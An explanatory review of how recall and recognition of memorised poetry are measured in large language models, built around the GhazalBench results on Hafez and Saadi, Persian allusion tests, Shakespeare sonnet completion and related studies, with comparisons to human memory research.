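# Recall and recognition of memorised text in large language models

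## What recall and recognition mean, and how each is tested in a language model

Recall and recognition are the two standard ways of testing memory. In a recall test, a person produces something from memory, such as the second line of a poem after hearing the first. In a recognition test, the person sees the line and must identify it, usually among other lines. Researchers now run both kinds of test on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out how much of its training text a model can reproduce or identify.

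The two tests can give very different results for the same text. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) tested models on Hafez, the fourteenth-century Persian poet whose verses Iranians often quote in conversation. Hafez wrote ghazals, poems made of couplets with a fixed metre and rhyme. In one couplet, the second verse describes tall, black-eyed, moon-faced beauties. Given the poet's name and the first verse, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced a line about friends, enemies and separation that Hafez never wrote. In the recognition test, the model sees a first verse and must choose which of three genuine Hafez verses completes the couplet. GPT-5.2 completed 44.5% of the couplets but chose the correct verse for 92.9%, so for at least 48% of them it could pick out a verse that it had failed to write.

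Recall means producing a text or fact from a cue that does not contain it. The cue is the part of the prompt that points to the target, such as a first line, a title or a prose summary. A recall test in which the model must continue a given text is called a completion test. Recognition means identifying a text or fact on seeing it. It is usually tested with a forced choice, in which the model must select one of the listed options. The wrong options are called distractors.

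### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole verse of n tokens is therefore a product:

P(verse | cue) = p(t₁ | cue) × p(t₂ | cue, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | cue, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

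The probability that a model recites a passage exactly falls as the passage gets longer, because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together. If each token of a ten-token verse has a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole verse has a probability of about 0.35. In a forced-choice test, the model only has to produce the letter of its chosen option.

The result also depends on how each token is picked. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Suppose the true verse opens with a token of probability 0.45, a rival opening has 0.55, and the rest of the true verse is almost certain once it has begun. Greedy decoding will produce the rival every time,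 while sampling will produce the true verse in nearly half of all attempts. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh set the temperature to 0, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. A failure in their completion test therefore doesn't show whether the verse had almost no probability or was nearly as probable as the model's output.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over very large amounts of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that comes next in the text more probable. The model does not store separate copies of the texts. It can write a verse of Hafez because its parameters make each successive token likely. A text counts as encoded in the parameters if the model reproduces it correctly in some favourable context. In post-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions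 and behave as an assistant. Many current models also generate thinking, which is text written before the answer to work through the question.

A model fresh from pretraining, known as a base model, continues the text it is given, which complicates comparisons with assistant models. When Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh ran a further completion test on base models, they supplied only a poet's name and a line, and took the next line of output as the answer. They gave assistant models a full set of instructions, including one not to invent anything. They kept web search off throughout, because a model could otherwise look up the poem instead of recalling it from its parameters.

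### Scoring the answers

A completion test needs a rule for how closely an answer must match the target text. The strictest rule is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it reproduces the target wording exactly or almost exactly. Tests usually measure small differences by edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh first removed differences in spelling convention, such as Arabic variants of Persian letters. They then allowed one edit in a verse of fewer than 40 characters, two in a verse of 40 to 79, and three in a longer verse.

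For answers that missed this mark, they computed the character error rate, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the true verse. A rate of 0.2 or less counted as a partial match, and their completion scores include both exact and partial matches. The second verses in their Persian set average about 31 characters, so a typical verse could contain six wrong characters and still count as a partial match. They chose 0.2 after comparing four thresholds with human judgements of which answers were nearly correct.

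One failed answer shows how strict the scoring is. The true verse means roughly that no one has solved, or will solve, this riddle by wisdom. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which was given the words of the verse in scrambled order in this version of the test, left out "has solved" and two small words and changed the opening. Correcting its answer takes 13 edits on a verse of 40 characters, an error rate of 0.325, so the answer scores zero. A complete invention would also have scored zero, as would a prose paraphrase that kept the meaning. Giving the paraphrase no credit is reasonable if the question is about exact wording, but it means that a low completion score can hide a good deal of partial knowledge.

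Scoring a forced choice looks simpler because accuracy is the share of questions answered with the right letter. Testers shuffle the options because models can favour a position in the list. Forced choice also avoids a problem with asking "have you seen this before?", where a model that always says yes would get a perfect score on the items it had seen. *Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) reports a similar problem with a small model, Mistral 7B Instruct, using a list of 48 words supplied in the conversation, which tests memory for the prompt, not for training data. When the questions came later in the chat, the model accepted 46% of the words it had been shown and between 41% and 50% of various words that were not on the list, so the 46% is not evidence of recognition.

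Forced choice has its own problem, which is that guesses succeed. With k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the guessing correction:

s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A model that gets 60 of 100 three-option questions right has a score of (0.60 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.40 after correction for guessing. The correction assumes that the model knew 40 answers and guessed the other 60, getting 20 of them right. With only two options, the same 60% would be corrected to 20%. Completion needs no such correction because the chance of guessing a whole verse is practically nil. Comparing raw scores on the two tests therefore overstates the gap between them.

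The correction assumes that the model either knows each answer or guesses blindly, which is often false. A model with no memory of the poems might always be able to rule out one of three options because it does not fit the sense of the first verse. It would then choose correctly half the time, and its corrected score would imply that it knew a quarter of the answers. The remedy is to choose distractors that are as plausible as the true answer to anyone who does not know the text, since no formula can fix this problem.

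### Three accounts from research on human memory

People, too, usually do better at recognition than at recall, and psychologists have proposed several explanations. Their evidence comes from experiments on people, and a language model may not remember in the same way, but researchers can test each explanation as a hypothesis about models.

The oldest idea is that each item in memory has a single strength and that recognition has a lower threshold than recall, so a trace too weak for someone to produce a line may still let them recognise it. The psychologist Endel Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, summarised similar explanations then current: a recognition test offers fewer alternatives, and identifying an item takes less information than reproducing it unaided. Tulving later proposed thresholds of his own. In the experiment that Chauvet adapted, people who saw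 a word from the list they had studied said it was familiar 78% of the time. Another group, asked to name a list word that the cue brought to mind, produced one 69% of the time, even though the cue was itself on the list. Tulving proposed that naming an item takes better information than judging it familiar, and that this information comes from the memory trace and the cue together rather than from a single strength belonging to the item.

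Findings in people suggest that recall and recognition do not depend on memory strength alone. For example, instructions that lead people to organise a list help them recall it but make little difference to recognition. According to the review *Familiarity Breeds Attempts*, theorists have moved from explaining recognition by strength towards dividing it into two processes, knowing that one has met a thing before and knowing what it was. If strength were all that mattered, a language model should begin to recognise a text after fewer exposures than it needs to recall it, and it should never recall a text it cannot recognise.

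Generation-recognition theory holds that recall is harder than recognition because it requires a search. To recall a word, a person first generates candidates and then recognises the right one. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so no search is needed. If a language model failed to recall a verse, the theory would imply that the model did not generate the true verse but could have recognised it if it had. Drawing many samples should then help. In its original form, the theory also implied that recall cannot be better than recognition, because recognising the item is one of the steps in recalling it.

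Tulving's 1968 experiment went against that implication. Sixteen students learned 48 word pairs, such as AIR-PORT, until they could twice in a row give the second word of every pair when given the first. They then went through a printed list of 96 words, with no time limit, and checked off the second words they had learned. On average they missed 4.6 of the 48, about 10%, though they had just recalled all of them. Tulving's explanation was that AIR was a better cue for recalling PORT than PORT alone was for remembering having learned it. He argued that recall could not be better than recognition if the cues were identical.

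Tulving and Thomson developed this in 1973 into the principle of encoding specificity, which holds that a cue works only if the information in it was part of what the person stored. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes their procedure. People studied weakly related pairs such as whisky-WATER. They then saw a different cue, such as lake, and wrote down six words it suggested, often including "water". When asked to circle any words they had studied, they recognised only 24% of the targets they had just written. Given the original cues again, they recalled 63%. Thinking of water as something to swim in apparently did little to remind people of water as something to drink, the sense they had studied with whisky.

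Defenders of generation-recognition theory replied that "water" has several senses, each with its own entry in memory, and that the recognition test may lead to the wrong entry. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, tested this with 24 students, who relied on what they already knew of surnames instead of studying a list. The students circled the names they took to be those of famous people, then tried to supply the same names from clues. For common surnames such as Cooper, they had failed to recognise about 35% of the names they went on to recall. For surnames that belong to only one well-known person, such as Kierkegaard, the figure was 1.4%, although overall recognition was almost the same for both kinds of surname. This is good evidence that ambiguity produces much of this recognition failure, at least for names. Encoding specificity is consistent with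 the result but, as Muter pointed out, does not explain why unique names should behave differently.

For language models, encoding specificity implies that the form of the question matters. In pretraining data, a verse usually follows the one before it and rarely appears as a quiz option. The first verse should therefore be a better cue than the quiz, and a model might recall lines it fails to recognise. GPT-5.2's results on Hafez show the opposite pattern. This does not refute encoding specificity, because the completion prompt also surrounds the first verse with instructions that were not in the poem.

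Most of these experiments used single words, but Rubin (1977), in *Very long-term memory for prose and verse*, asked American undergraduates to recall five passages they had picked up while growing up. They recalled the passages incompletely but word for word, with no sign of reconstructing the text from its meaning. Prompts such as first letters or the music helped them recall more, and they tended to start and stop where a speaker would take a breath. Rubin explained this as a chain in which each stored piece of wording brings up the next. This resembles a model writing token by token, but the students left gaps where they could not remember the words, while GPT-5.2 filled the gap in Hafez with a verse it made up.

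## Hafez and Saadi: models that cannot continue a couplet but can pick its second verse

GPT-5.2's scores on Hafez come from a benchmark of 936 Persian couplets, 438 by Hafez and 498 by Saadi, a thirteenth-century poet whom Iranians also quote from memory. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh based it on an everyday exchange in which one person begins a couplet and expects the other to finish it, or at least to know it. GPT-5.2 could often finish Hafez's couplets. The other six models rarely could, but they picked the right verse from three options about half the time or more. It is much less clear how many of those correct choices came from memory.

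### How the test works

Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh took the first 100 ghazals from each poet's Divan, or collected poems. Both books arrange the poems alphabetically by the last letter of the rhyme, so the selection does not deliberately favour famous ones. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract each couplet and a prose explanation of it from printed editions, then checked the output against the books by hand. They left out any ghazal that did not share its metre with another by the same poet. To limit costs, they then drew 50 ghazals per poet at random. Rerunning the Saadi tests on all 100 ghazals barely changed the scores.

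The completion prompt is an instruction in Persian to give only the authentic second verse from the Divan. It doesn't offer "I don't know" as an option, so a model that follows the format has to produce a verse.

In the recognition test, one distractor comes from another couplet of the same ghazal, so it has the right metre. The other comes from a different ghazal in the same metre. To make this one harder to rule out, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh chose the candidate closest in meaning to the true verse. They measured closeness with an embedding model, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

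The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reached a more pessimistic conclusion than the revised version from August. It covered Hafez but not Saadi, and tested four models, not including GPT-5.2. The best model completed 7.1% of the couplets without an extra cue, and the paper attributed the weakness to the scarcity of Persian literature in training data. The August version covers both poets and tests seven models. Some scores also changed, with Gemma 3 27B's completion rate falling from 2.0% to 0.2% and its recognition rate from 59.1% to 51.6%.

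### Scores on the two tests

The table gives the August results for Hafez in whole percentages. Several figures are calculated from the paper's significance tests, which compare two models by counting the couplets that only one of them got right. The last column applies the guessing correction for three options.

| Model | Completed | Chose correctly | Chose correctly, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
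| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 93 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 66 | 49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 59 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | under 1 | 52 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | 51 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | under 1 | 49 | 24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 20 |

Gemma 3 27B completed one couplet out of 438 but scored 51.6% on recognition. Correcting for guessing lowers the recognition score to about 27%. The gap between recall and recognition is still large, but about half what it was before the correction.

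The two tests also rank the models differently. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer couplets than either DeepSeek model but picked the correct second verse more often than both. If the tests measured only memory for Hafez, they should rank the models in roughly the same order, so something else must affect at least one of them. Skill at reading Persian verse could raise a model's recognition score, or a tendency to avoid reciting could lower its completion score.

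On Saadi, GPT-5.2 completed 13 of 498 couplets (2.6%) and picked the correct second verse for 85.5%, or about 78% after correction. The two DeepSeek models completed almost none. A general shortage of Persian text, the explanation in the March version, cannot account for GPT-5.2's drop from 44.5% on Hafez to 2.6% on Saadi, because both poets wrote ghazals in Persian and the prompts differed only in the poet's name. Hafez's ghazals may have appeared far more often than Saadi's in GPT-5.2's training data, but OpenAI has not published that data, and Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh leave the cause open.

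GPT-5.2's completion score was 42 percentage points lower for Saadi than for Hafez, but its recognition score was only about 7 points lower. The single-strength account of human memory predicts a similar pattern if Saadi's verses left weaker traces than Hafez's.

If GPT-5.2 chose correctly for every couplet it could complete, it also chose correctly for 212 of the 243 Hafez couplets it could not complete (87%) and 413 of the 485 such Saadi couplets (85%). These rates are nearly the same, even though GPT-5.2 could often recite Hafez and could hardly recite Saadi at all. This suggests that it was mostly working out which verse fitted, since the similarity would be a coincidence if its choices depended mainly on traces left by exposure. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the Hafez couplets that GPT-5.2 failed to complete are presumably the less familiar ones.

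Many of the wrong completions were inventions, like GPT-5.2's verse about friends and enemies. Others gave the meaning in flat prose. In one couplet, Hafez asks the beloved to remember admirers who drink wine. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been given an explanation of the couplet, wrote a line asking the beloved to spare a thought for luckless lovers. DeepSeek R1 once replied with a genuine verse by Hafez about being free of whatever takes the colour of attachment, but it comes from a different ghazal. The answer scored zero, although the model had memorised the verse and recited it word for word in response to the wrong cue.

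### What happened when the prompt contained more information

Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh repeated the completion test with four kinds of extra cue. The table shows the effect on Hafez for the four models that completed more than 2% of the couplets. The percentages are again rounded and partly calculated from the significance tests.

| Model | No extra cue | Prose explanation | Paraphrased explanation | Two words of the verse | All its words, shuffled |
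|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 52 | 45 | 34 | 23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

The prose explanation comes from a printed commentary and covers the whole couplet, so it gives away the meaning of the missing verse. In one example, the first verse tells a flower that pride in its beauty perhaps did not let it do something, and the explanation adds that this was asking how its lover, the nightingale, was doing. Providing the explanation raised GPT-5.2's score on Hafez from 44.5% to 51.6%, a net gain of 31 couplets. The same kind of cue raised its score on Saadi from 2.6% to 10.8%.

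An explanation can help by supplying the meaning or by supplying words that also occur in the verse. To separate these effects, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite every explanation with the same meaning but different vocabulary. Automatic measures showed high similarity in meaning and very little overlap in wording. With the rewritten explanations, GPT-5.2's score on Hafez returned to exactly 44.5%. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh concluded that explanations help partly through shared words.

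That conclusion seems right, but the rewriting changed more than vocabulary. In the example above, "nightingale" became "lovesick bird", which loses part of the content because the nightingale is a stock figure in Persian poetry. The return to 44.5% therefore doesn't prove that meaning alone is useless as a cue.

For the third cue, Gemini 3 Flash picked the two words of the missing verse that a person would be most likely to remember after forgetting the rest. With this cue, GPT-5.2's score on Hafez fell to about 34% and DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse, although people might expect such a hint to help. One of DeepSeek R1's answers opens correctly with the hyacinth's tress but continues with words Hafez did not write.

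On Saadi, however, the two words raised GPT-5.2's score from 2.6% to at least 7%, so they do not always lower the score. They may push the model towards composing a verse that contains them. That would do little harm when the model could not recite the verse anyway, but a lot when the first verse alone would have been enough.

The fourth cue contains every word of the missing verse in scrambled order. The prompt includes two worked examples and an instruction to rearrange the words without adding or removing any. This was the most useful cue on Hafez for the DeepSeek models and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though none of them scored above about 13%. GPT-5.2 fell to about 23%, half its score without any extra cue.

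GPT-5.2 wrote the second verse of more than 90 couplets correctly from the first verse alone, but failed when it was also given all the words in scrambled order. The longer prompt removed no information, since it still contained the first verse and the model could have ignored the scrambled words. The model had certainly encoded these second verses, because it had produced them, but the longer prompt prevented it from retrieving them.

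Encoding specificity is one possible explanation, because a scrambled list of words resembles nothing in the original text. Putting the list between the first verse and the answer could weaken the first verse, which was the model's best cue. The instructions may have reduced recall more than the words did, because they turn the task from reciting into solving a puzzle. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh did not test the two separately, which they could have done by giving the scrambled words with the ordinary instructions.

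The scoring rule adds to the difficulty, because a model can get every word of a verse right and still fail if one is in the wrong place. The rule allows only six edits in a verse of average length. Moving a four-letter word and its space from one end of the verse to the other can take ten, five to delete them and five to reinsert them.

Extra cues had a much stronger effect on recognition. In the March version, adding the prose explanation raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 66.0% to 98.9% and Gemma 3 27B's from 59.1% to 97.3%. With a paraphrased explanation, they scored 97.7% and 93.4%. In the August results, GPT-5.2 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 27 percentage points with no extra cue, but the difference was not statistically significant with the explanation.

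Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh did not test recognition with the two-word cue, because spotting those words among the options would have been too easy. For the shuffled-word cue, they instead showed the model the true verse and a scrambled version of it, and asked which was authentic. Guessing yields 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95.4%, Gemma 3 27B 86.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 79.0% and Gemma 3 12B 65.3%.

In this condition, Gemma 3 27B could tell the right word order from a wrong one in 86.8% of cases, but it put the same words in the right order itself in only about 1.4%. The prompt contained the words both times, so the difference cannot come from the model having forgotten them, and judging a finished line is an easier task for it than building one.

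### Whether a correct choice shows that the verse was stored

GPT-5.2 had memorised some Hafez couplets that it could not always recall, since it completed them in one condition and missed them in another. Where a model could only recognise a couplet, we can't conclude that it had memorised it, because someone could probably have chosen the correct second verse without remembering the poem.

The two verses of a couplet are related in meaning. In one sample question, the first verse says that dwelling on the beloved's hair is not for novices. The options for the second verse are that going beneath the chain is the way of the daring, that a subtlety of love comes from spiritual wayfaring, and that eternal salvation lies in causing little harm. A reader who has never read Hafez can match the daring with the novice, and anyone used to Persian love poetry will recognise the chain as the beloved's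 hair. In another question, the first verse rules out speaking of love aloud. In the correct option, the speaker asks the cupbearer to pour the wine and cut the conversation short, while the other two options are about the poet's dignity and a flirt who should be less proud.

The embedding model does not remove this problem. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh used it to find a distractor similar to the true verse, but a similar verse can still make little sense after the first verse. The embedding model is also general-purpose and may measure similarity poorly in medieval poetry.

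Rhyme can also help a model guess the answer. The second verses of a ghazal all rhyme, so the true verse rhymes with a distractor taken from the same ghazal, but usually not with one from a different ghazal. In both sample questions just described, two of the options rhyme and the third does not. A model that discards the third and guesses between the other two can be right half the time without knowing the poem.

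The weaker models, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 3 12B and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, scored between 46% and 52%. With 438 questions, luck alone can easily move a score four or five percentage points away from a true rate of 50%, so none of these scores is clearly different from 50%. If the guessing correction should assume two plausible options, Gemma 3 27B's result falls from 27% to about 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 49% to 32%, while GPT-5.2's is still about 86%.

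In the March version, models that answered wrongly tended to choose the distractor from the same ghazal, as they would if they were ruling out the verse that did not rhyme. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh suggest instead that models respond to the theme or style a ghazal's couplets share. Earlier work by Asgari, Ghassemi and Finlayson (2013) supports this. They analysed the vocabulary of almost 18,000 ghazals and found that, on average, a ghazal has a unity of theme across the whole poem, not just within each couplet. A distractor from the same poem could then attract wrong answers through its content as well as its rhyme. Under either explanation, the weaker models could produce their results with little memory of the poems.

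The rhyme clue is less obvious in Persian than an English description suggests. Because the poems come from the opening, alphabetically arranged part of each Divan, many of them rhyme on the same final letter. In both sample questions, all three options end in the letter for "t" and differ in the sounds before it. A model would have to detect those sounds from Persian spelling, which omits most short vowels. An opening couplet gives a clearer clue because its first verse rhymes with the rest of the poem, but each ghazal has only one, so opening couplets make up at most about 50 of the 438. Using three options with the same rhyme would show how much the clue matters.

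A model given the prose explanation hardly needs to remember the couplet to pick its second verse. In the question about speaking of love, the cupbearer should pour the wine and end the conversation, according to the explanation, and the right option repeats this in verse. With such help, Gemma 3 27B scored over 97% in the March version. In the August completion test, however, it completed only one couplet out of 438, with or without the explanation. Its near-perfect recognition with an explanation is therefore evidence that it can read Hafez, but not that it remembers him. The March version also had the models turn couplets into plain prose, which they did well.

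The same objection applies to choosing between a true verse and a scrambled one, because scrambling usually damages the grammar and the metre. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh warn that success on the matching completion task may come from grammar and metre as well as from memory. They claim only that their matched distractors reduce the chance of an easy elimination. They describe the cues as tools for diagnosis, not as models of human memory, and in March they listed their reliance on a single style of prompt as a limitation.

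The benchmark lacks poems that no model could have memorised. A living poet could write ghazals in the style and metres of Hafez, and the same questions about them would show how often a model can find the second verse by reading alone. *Neo-Classic* (2026) applies this kind of control to classical Chinese poetry, comparing results on two types of verse, one of which models could not have learned. The control there addresses the reverse concern, that memorised poems would make models look better at understanding poetry than they are. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh deliberately chose poems that models had probably seen, which suits their interest in quotation but leaves no baseline for reading skill.

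Without that baseline, GPT-5.2's results are the hardest to interpret. Its scores are far too high for the rhyme clue alone to explain. Reading skill could explain much of the rest, and the model's similar scores on the unrecalled couplets of both poets support this. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads Hafez well enough to match GPT-5.2 when an explanation is available, and it scores only 66% without one. If ordinary good reading led to the right verse 85% of the time, Claude should have done better. GPT-5.2 either draws much finer inferences from a first verse or has some memory of verses it cannot write. Such memory seems likely for at least some of Hafez, since the model can recite nearly half the couplets, but it is much more speculative for Saadi.

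A model that partly remembers a couplet may give the true second verse a higher probability than either distractor, but a lower one than some other wording when it writes freely. This would not require a separate store of memories available to recognition but not to recall. Several of the same models do far better with Shakespeare's sonnets, so the low completion rate does not apply to poetry in general. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may well complete more of Hafez. A higher completion score would be easy to interpret, but a higher recognition score would still be open to the same doubts.

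### Allusions in Persian poetry

Unlike the work on ghazals, an earlier study of Persian literature included a separate test of what the models know. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs Through Persian Allusions*, Nobakhtian, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2025) tested eleven models on allusions, which are indirect references to stories, scripture and legend. They collected 200 couplets containing allusions. In the open test, a model had to say what a couplet alluded to. In the multiple-choice test, it chose one of five possible allusions or answered that there was none. In a third test, the model had to explain each of 127 named allusions, and an expert accepted only complete and accurate explanations.

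OpenAI's GPT-4.1 explained 97.6% of the allusions. It identified 93.5% of them in the couplets with a list and 74.0% without one. Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 88.5% with a list to 58.5% without one, although it could explain 86.6% of the allusions by name. Most of these models' errors in the open test came from failing to connect a couplet with a story they could explain. This is a failure to recall a fact from an indirect cue, which is different from failing to reproduce exact wording but produces a similar gap.

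In the story of Joseph, known in Persian as Yusuf, women who catch sight of him are so struck by his beauty that they cut their hands instead of the fruit they are holding. DeepSeek R1 could explain this story and select it from a list, but it missed the allusion in a poem that mentioned cut hands and the fruit without naming Yusuf or his admirer Zulaikha. A list of options would have supplied the connection. In the example that Nobakhtian and colleagues print, the poem has someone cutting an orange and hurting a hand, and the correct option reads "The story of cutting hands when seeing Prophet Joseph".

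The option can also help a model that doesn't know the story. QwQ-32B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, fully explained only 44.9% of the allusions but chose correctly for 74.0% of the couplets, or about 69% after correction for guessing among six answers. Some couplets share an allusion, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Nobakhtian and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that the model was matching words. One couplet alludes to the execution of the mystic Hallaj. QwQ-32B showed no knowledge of him in the explanation test, but it chose the correct option, which shared the word "gallows" with the couplet. In another couplet, a reference to prayer and purification apparently led it to a saying about prayer and ablution that it could not explain.

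The study also includes a partial substitute for the missing control. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote new passages containing the same kinds of allusion, which no model could have memorised, and experts kept 75 that were clear and accurate. DeepSeek V3 chose the right allusion for 92.0% of them, almost the same as its 92.5% on the old couplets, while its score in the open test fell from 64.0% to 46.6%. High multiple-choice accuracy therefore did not depend on having seen the text before. It may have depended on knowing the stories, and in some cases on shared words. Shared words could also mislead a model. When a poem described a tree uprooted at the Prophet's command, QwQ-32B chose the Prophet's ascension to heaven, an unrelated story that also mentions him.

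## Shakespeare's sonnets: the effects of exposure and post-training

Given a line from a Shakespeare sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the next line correctly 96.3% of the time, but it completed only 3.6% of Hafez's couplets. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh added the sonnets to their benchmark to see whether the low Persian scores arose because models generally struggle to continue verse exactly. They drew 50 of the 154 sonnets at random and divided them into 350 pairs of consecutive lines. They gave each model Shakespeare's name and the first line of a pair, and asked for the authentic second line, with the same instruction not to invent one. In two other versions of the prompt, they added either two words of the missing line or all of its words in scrambled order. The table shows the percentage of lines each model completed.

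| Model | No extra cue | All the line's words, shuffled | Two words of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.6 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7 | 97.1 | 94.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7 | 24.0 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0 | 20.6 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The top four models can clearly continue verse word for word. They can hardly have worked out the lines from the sense or the rhyme, since most of the pairs do not rhyme. In a Shakespearean sonnet, the only neighbouring lines that rhyme are the last two. Length does not explain the lower Persian scores, because the missing sonnet lines are longer, averaging 42 characters against 31 for the missing Persian verses, and have about as many words.

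The sonnet results are also evidence against the explanation that Claude scored low on Hafez because it generally avoids reciting. Both poets are long out of copyright and the prompts are nearly identical, so a model that generally avoided reciting should have done badly on both.

Gemma 3 27B completed only 21 of the 350 lines and Llama 4 Scout completed 69, so their weakness is not specific to Persian. For the other models, the difference between Shakespeare and Hafez could come from the language, the form of the poem or the number of copies in the training data. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh consider greater exposure to Shakespeare plausible but cannot check it. GPT-5.2's much lower score on Saadi than on Hafez fits that explanation. Editions may also matter, because the text of the sonnets is stable, while a model that learned a couplet of Hafez from one edition could lose marks when scored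 against another.

All the English prompts asked for completion, so Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh did not measure a gap between recall and recognition in English. A recognition test on the sonnets could show almost no gap for Claude, but it would be more informative for Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B. If those two models picked the right line far more often than they wrote it, the gap would not be limited to Persian poetry.

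The scrambled-word cue halved GPT-5.2's score on Hafez's Persian verse but raised its score on the sonnets from 92.6% to 98.0%. The English prompt has the same instruction to rearrange the words, plus two worked examples from the sonnets, so those instructions do not block recall by themselves. The model may be better at unscrambling English when it cannot recite the line. The two-word hint could lower scores in English as well, and with it DeepSeek V3.2 got a net 71 fewer lines right.

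### Which English poems models can recite

*The Chatbot and the Canon* (D'Souza and Mimno, 2023) tested whether four models could retrieve 240 poems by 60 poets who had published in the United States. A poem counted as retrieved if the edit distance between the model's output and the original was at most 30% of the poem's length. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, retrieved 72 poems when the prompt asked for the poem and gave its first line and author, and 26 when the prompt was the first line alone. It could therefore reproduce at least 46 poems that it did not reproduce when given only the first line.

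Google's PaLM model did the same with a poem by Langston Hughes. It generated an invented poem about amber waves of grain when given only "I, too, sing America", but reproduced the real poem when asked to retrieve the Hughes poem that begins with that line.

The best predictor of whether ChatGPT could recite a poet's work was the poet's inclusion in the 1983 edition of *The Norton Anthology of Poetry*, a standard American textbook. The choice of edition probably matters little, because the other editions overlap with that one by 85% to 95% for the poets in the study. The length of a poet's Wikipedia page was a weaker predictor, and race and gender had no significant effect after controlling for the other factors. Inclusion in the anthology is presumably a proxy for exposure, since teachers, students and websites copy the poets in it more than others.

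Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024), in *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, ran a similar test on GPT-4 with about 4,100 poems, most of them in English. They gave the model each poem's title, author and first line, asked for the next five lines, and counted the poem as memorised if any five consecutive words matched the original. GPT-4 had memorised 41% of the poems by that rule. The researchers checked 300 poems by hand and found the rule right 97% of the time, though a model can match five words by accident if they form a common phrase.

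Walsh and colleagues then searched for the poems in Dolma, an open collection of training text with three trillion tokens. Dolma contained at least one line from 46% of the poems GPT-4 had memorised and 43% of all the poems, so being in Dolma made almost no difference to whether a poem was memorised. They concluded that GPT-4 had learned from poetry that is missing from Dolma, perhaps in published books. Their search recorded only whether a poem was present, which is a much weaker measure of exposure than how often it occurred.

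Later work on whole books found a clearer relation with popularity. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 32 books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old works. The model's ability to continue a book correlated at 0.5 with the book's number of ratings on Goodreads. It was best at continuing *The Communist Manifesto*, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Romeo and Juliet*. Popularity is still only a proxy for exposure, and only experiments that set the number of exposures can isolate its effect.

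### Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh ran the sonnet test on two smaller models, each as a base model and after instruction tuning, which is post-training to follow instructions. Google's Gemma 2 9B completed 20.6% of the lines as a base model and 4.6% after instruction tuning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.3% to 2.0%. Exposure during pretraining cannot account for these differences, because both versions of each model share the same pretraining.

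However, only the instruction-tuned versions received the full instructions, while the base models' prompt looked like a page from an edition of the sonnets. Part of the drop could therefore come from the wording around the line and not from post-training. Testing both versions with both prompts would show whether it does. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh call their result preliminary.

A base model with 9 billion parameters completed more than three times as many sonnet lines as Gemma 3 27B, a newer and much larger model that has been through post-training. It would be odd if Google had trained the larger model on so much less Shakespeare that it never learned the lines. Much of the text that Gemma 3 27B failed to write may well be stored in its parameters, which casts doubt on reading the main results as evidence that it never learned that text.

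Results from DeepSeek's two models suggest that post-training does not always suppress recitation. R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, completed 91.7% of the sonnet lines, while V3.2 completed 80.3%. With the two-word hint, R1 rose to 94.3% and V3.2 fell to 60.0%. R1 also did somewhat better on Hafez, but the two models' completion rates were level on Saadi.

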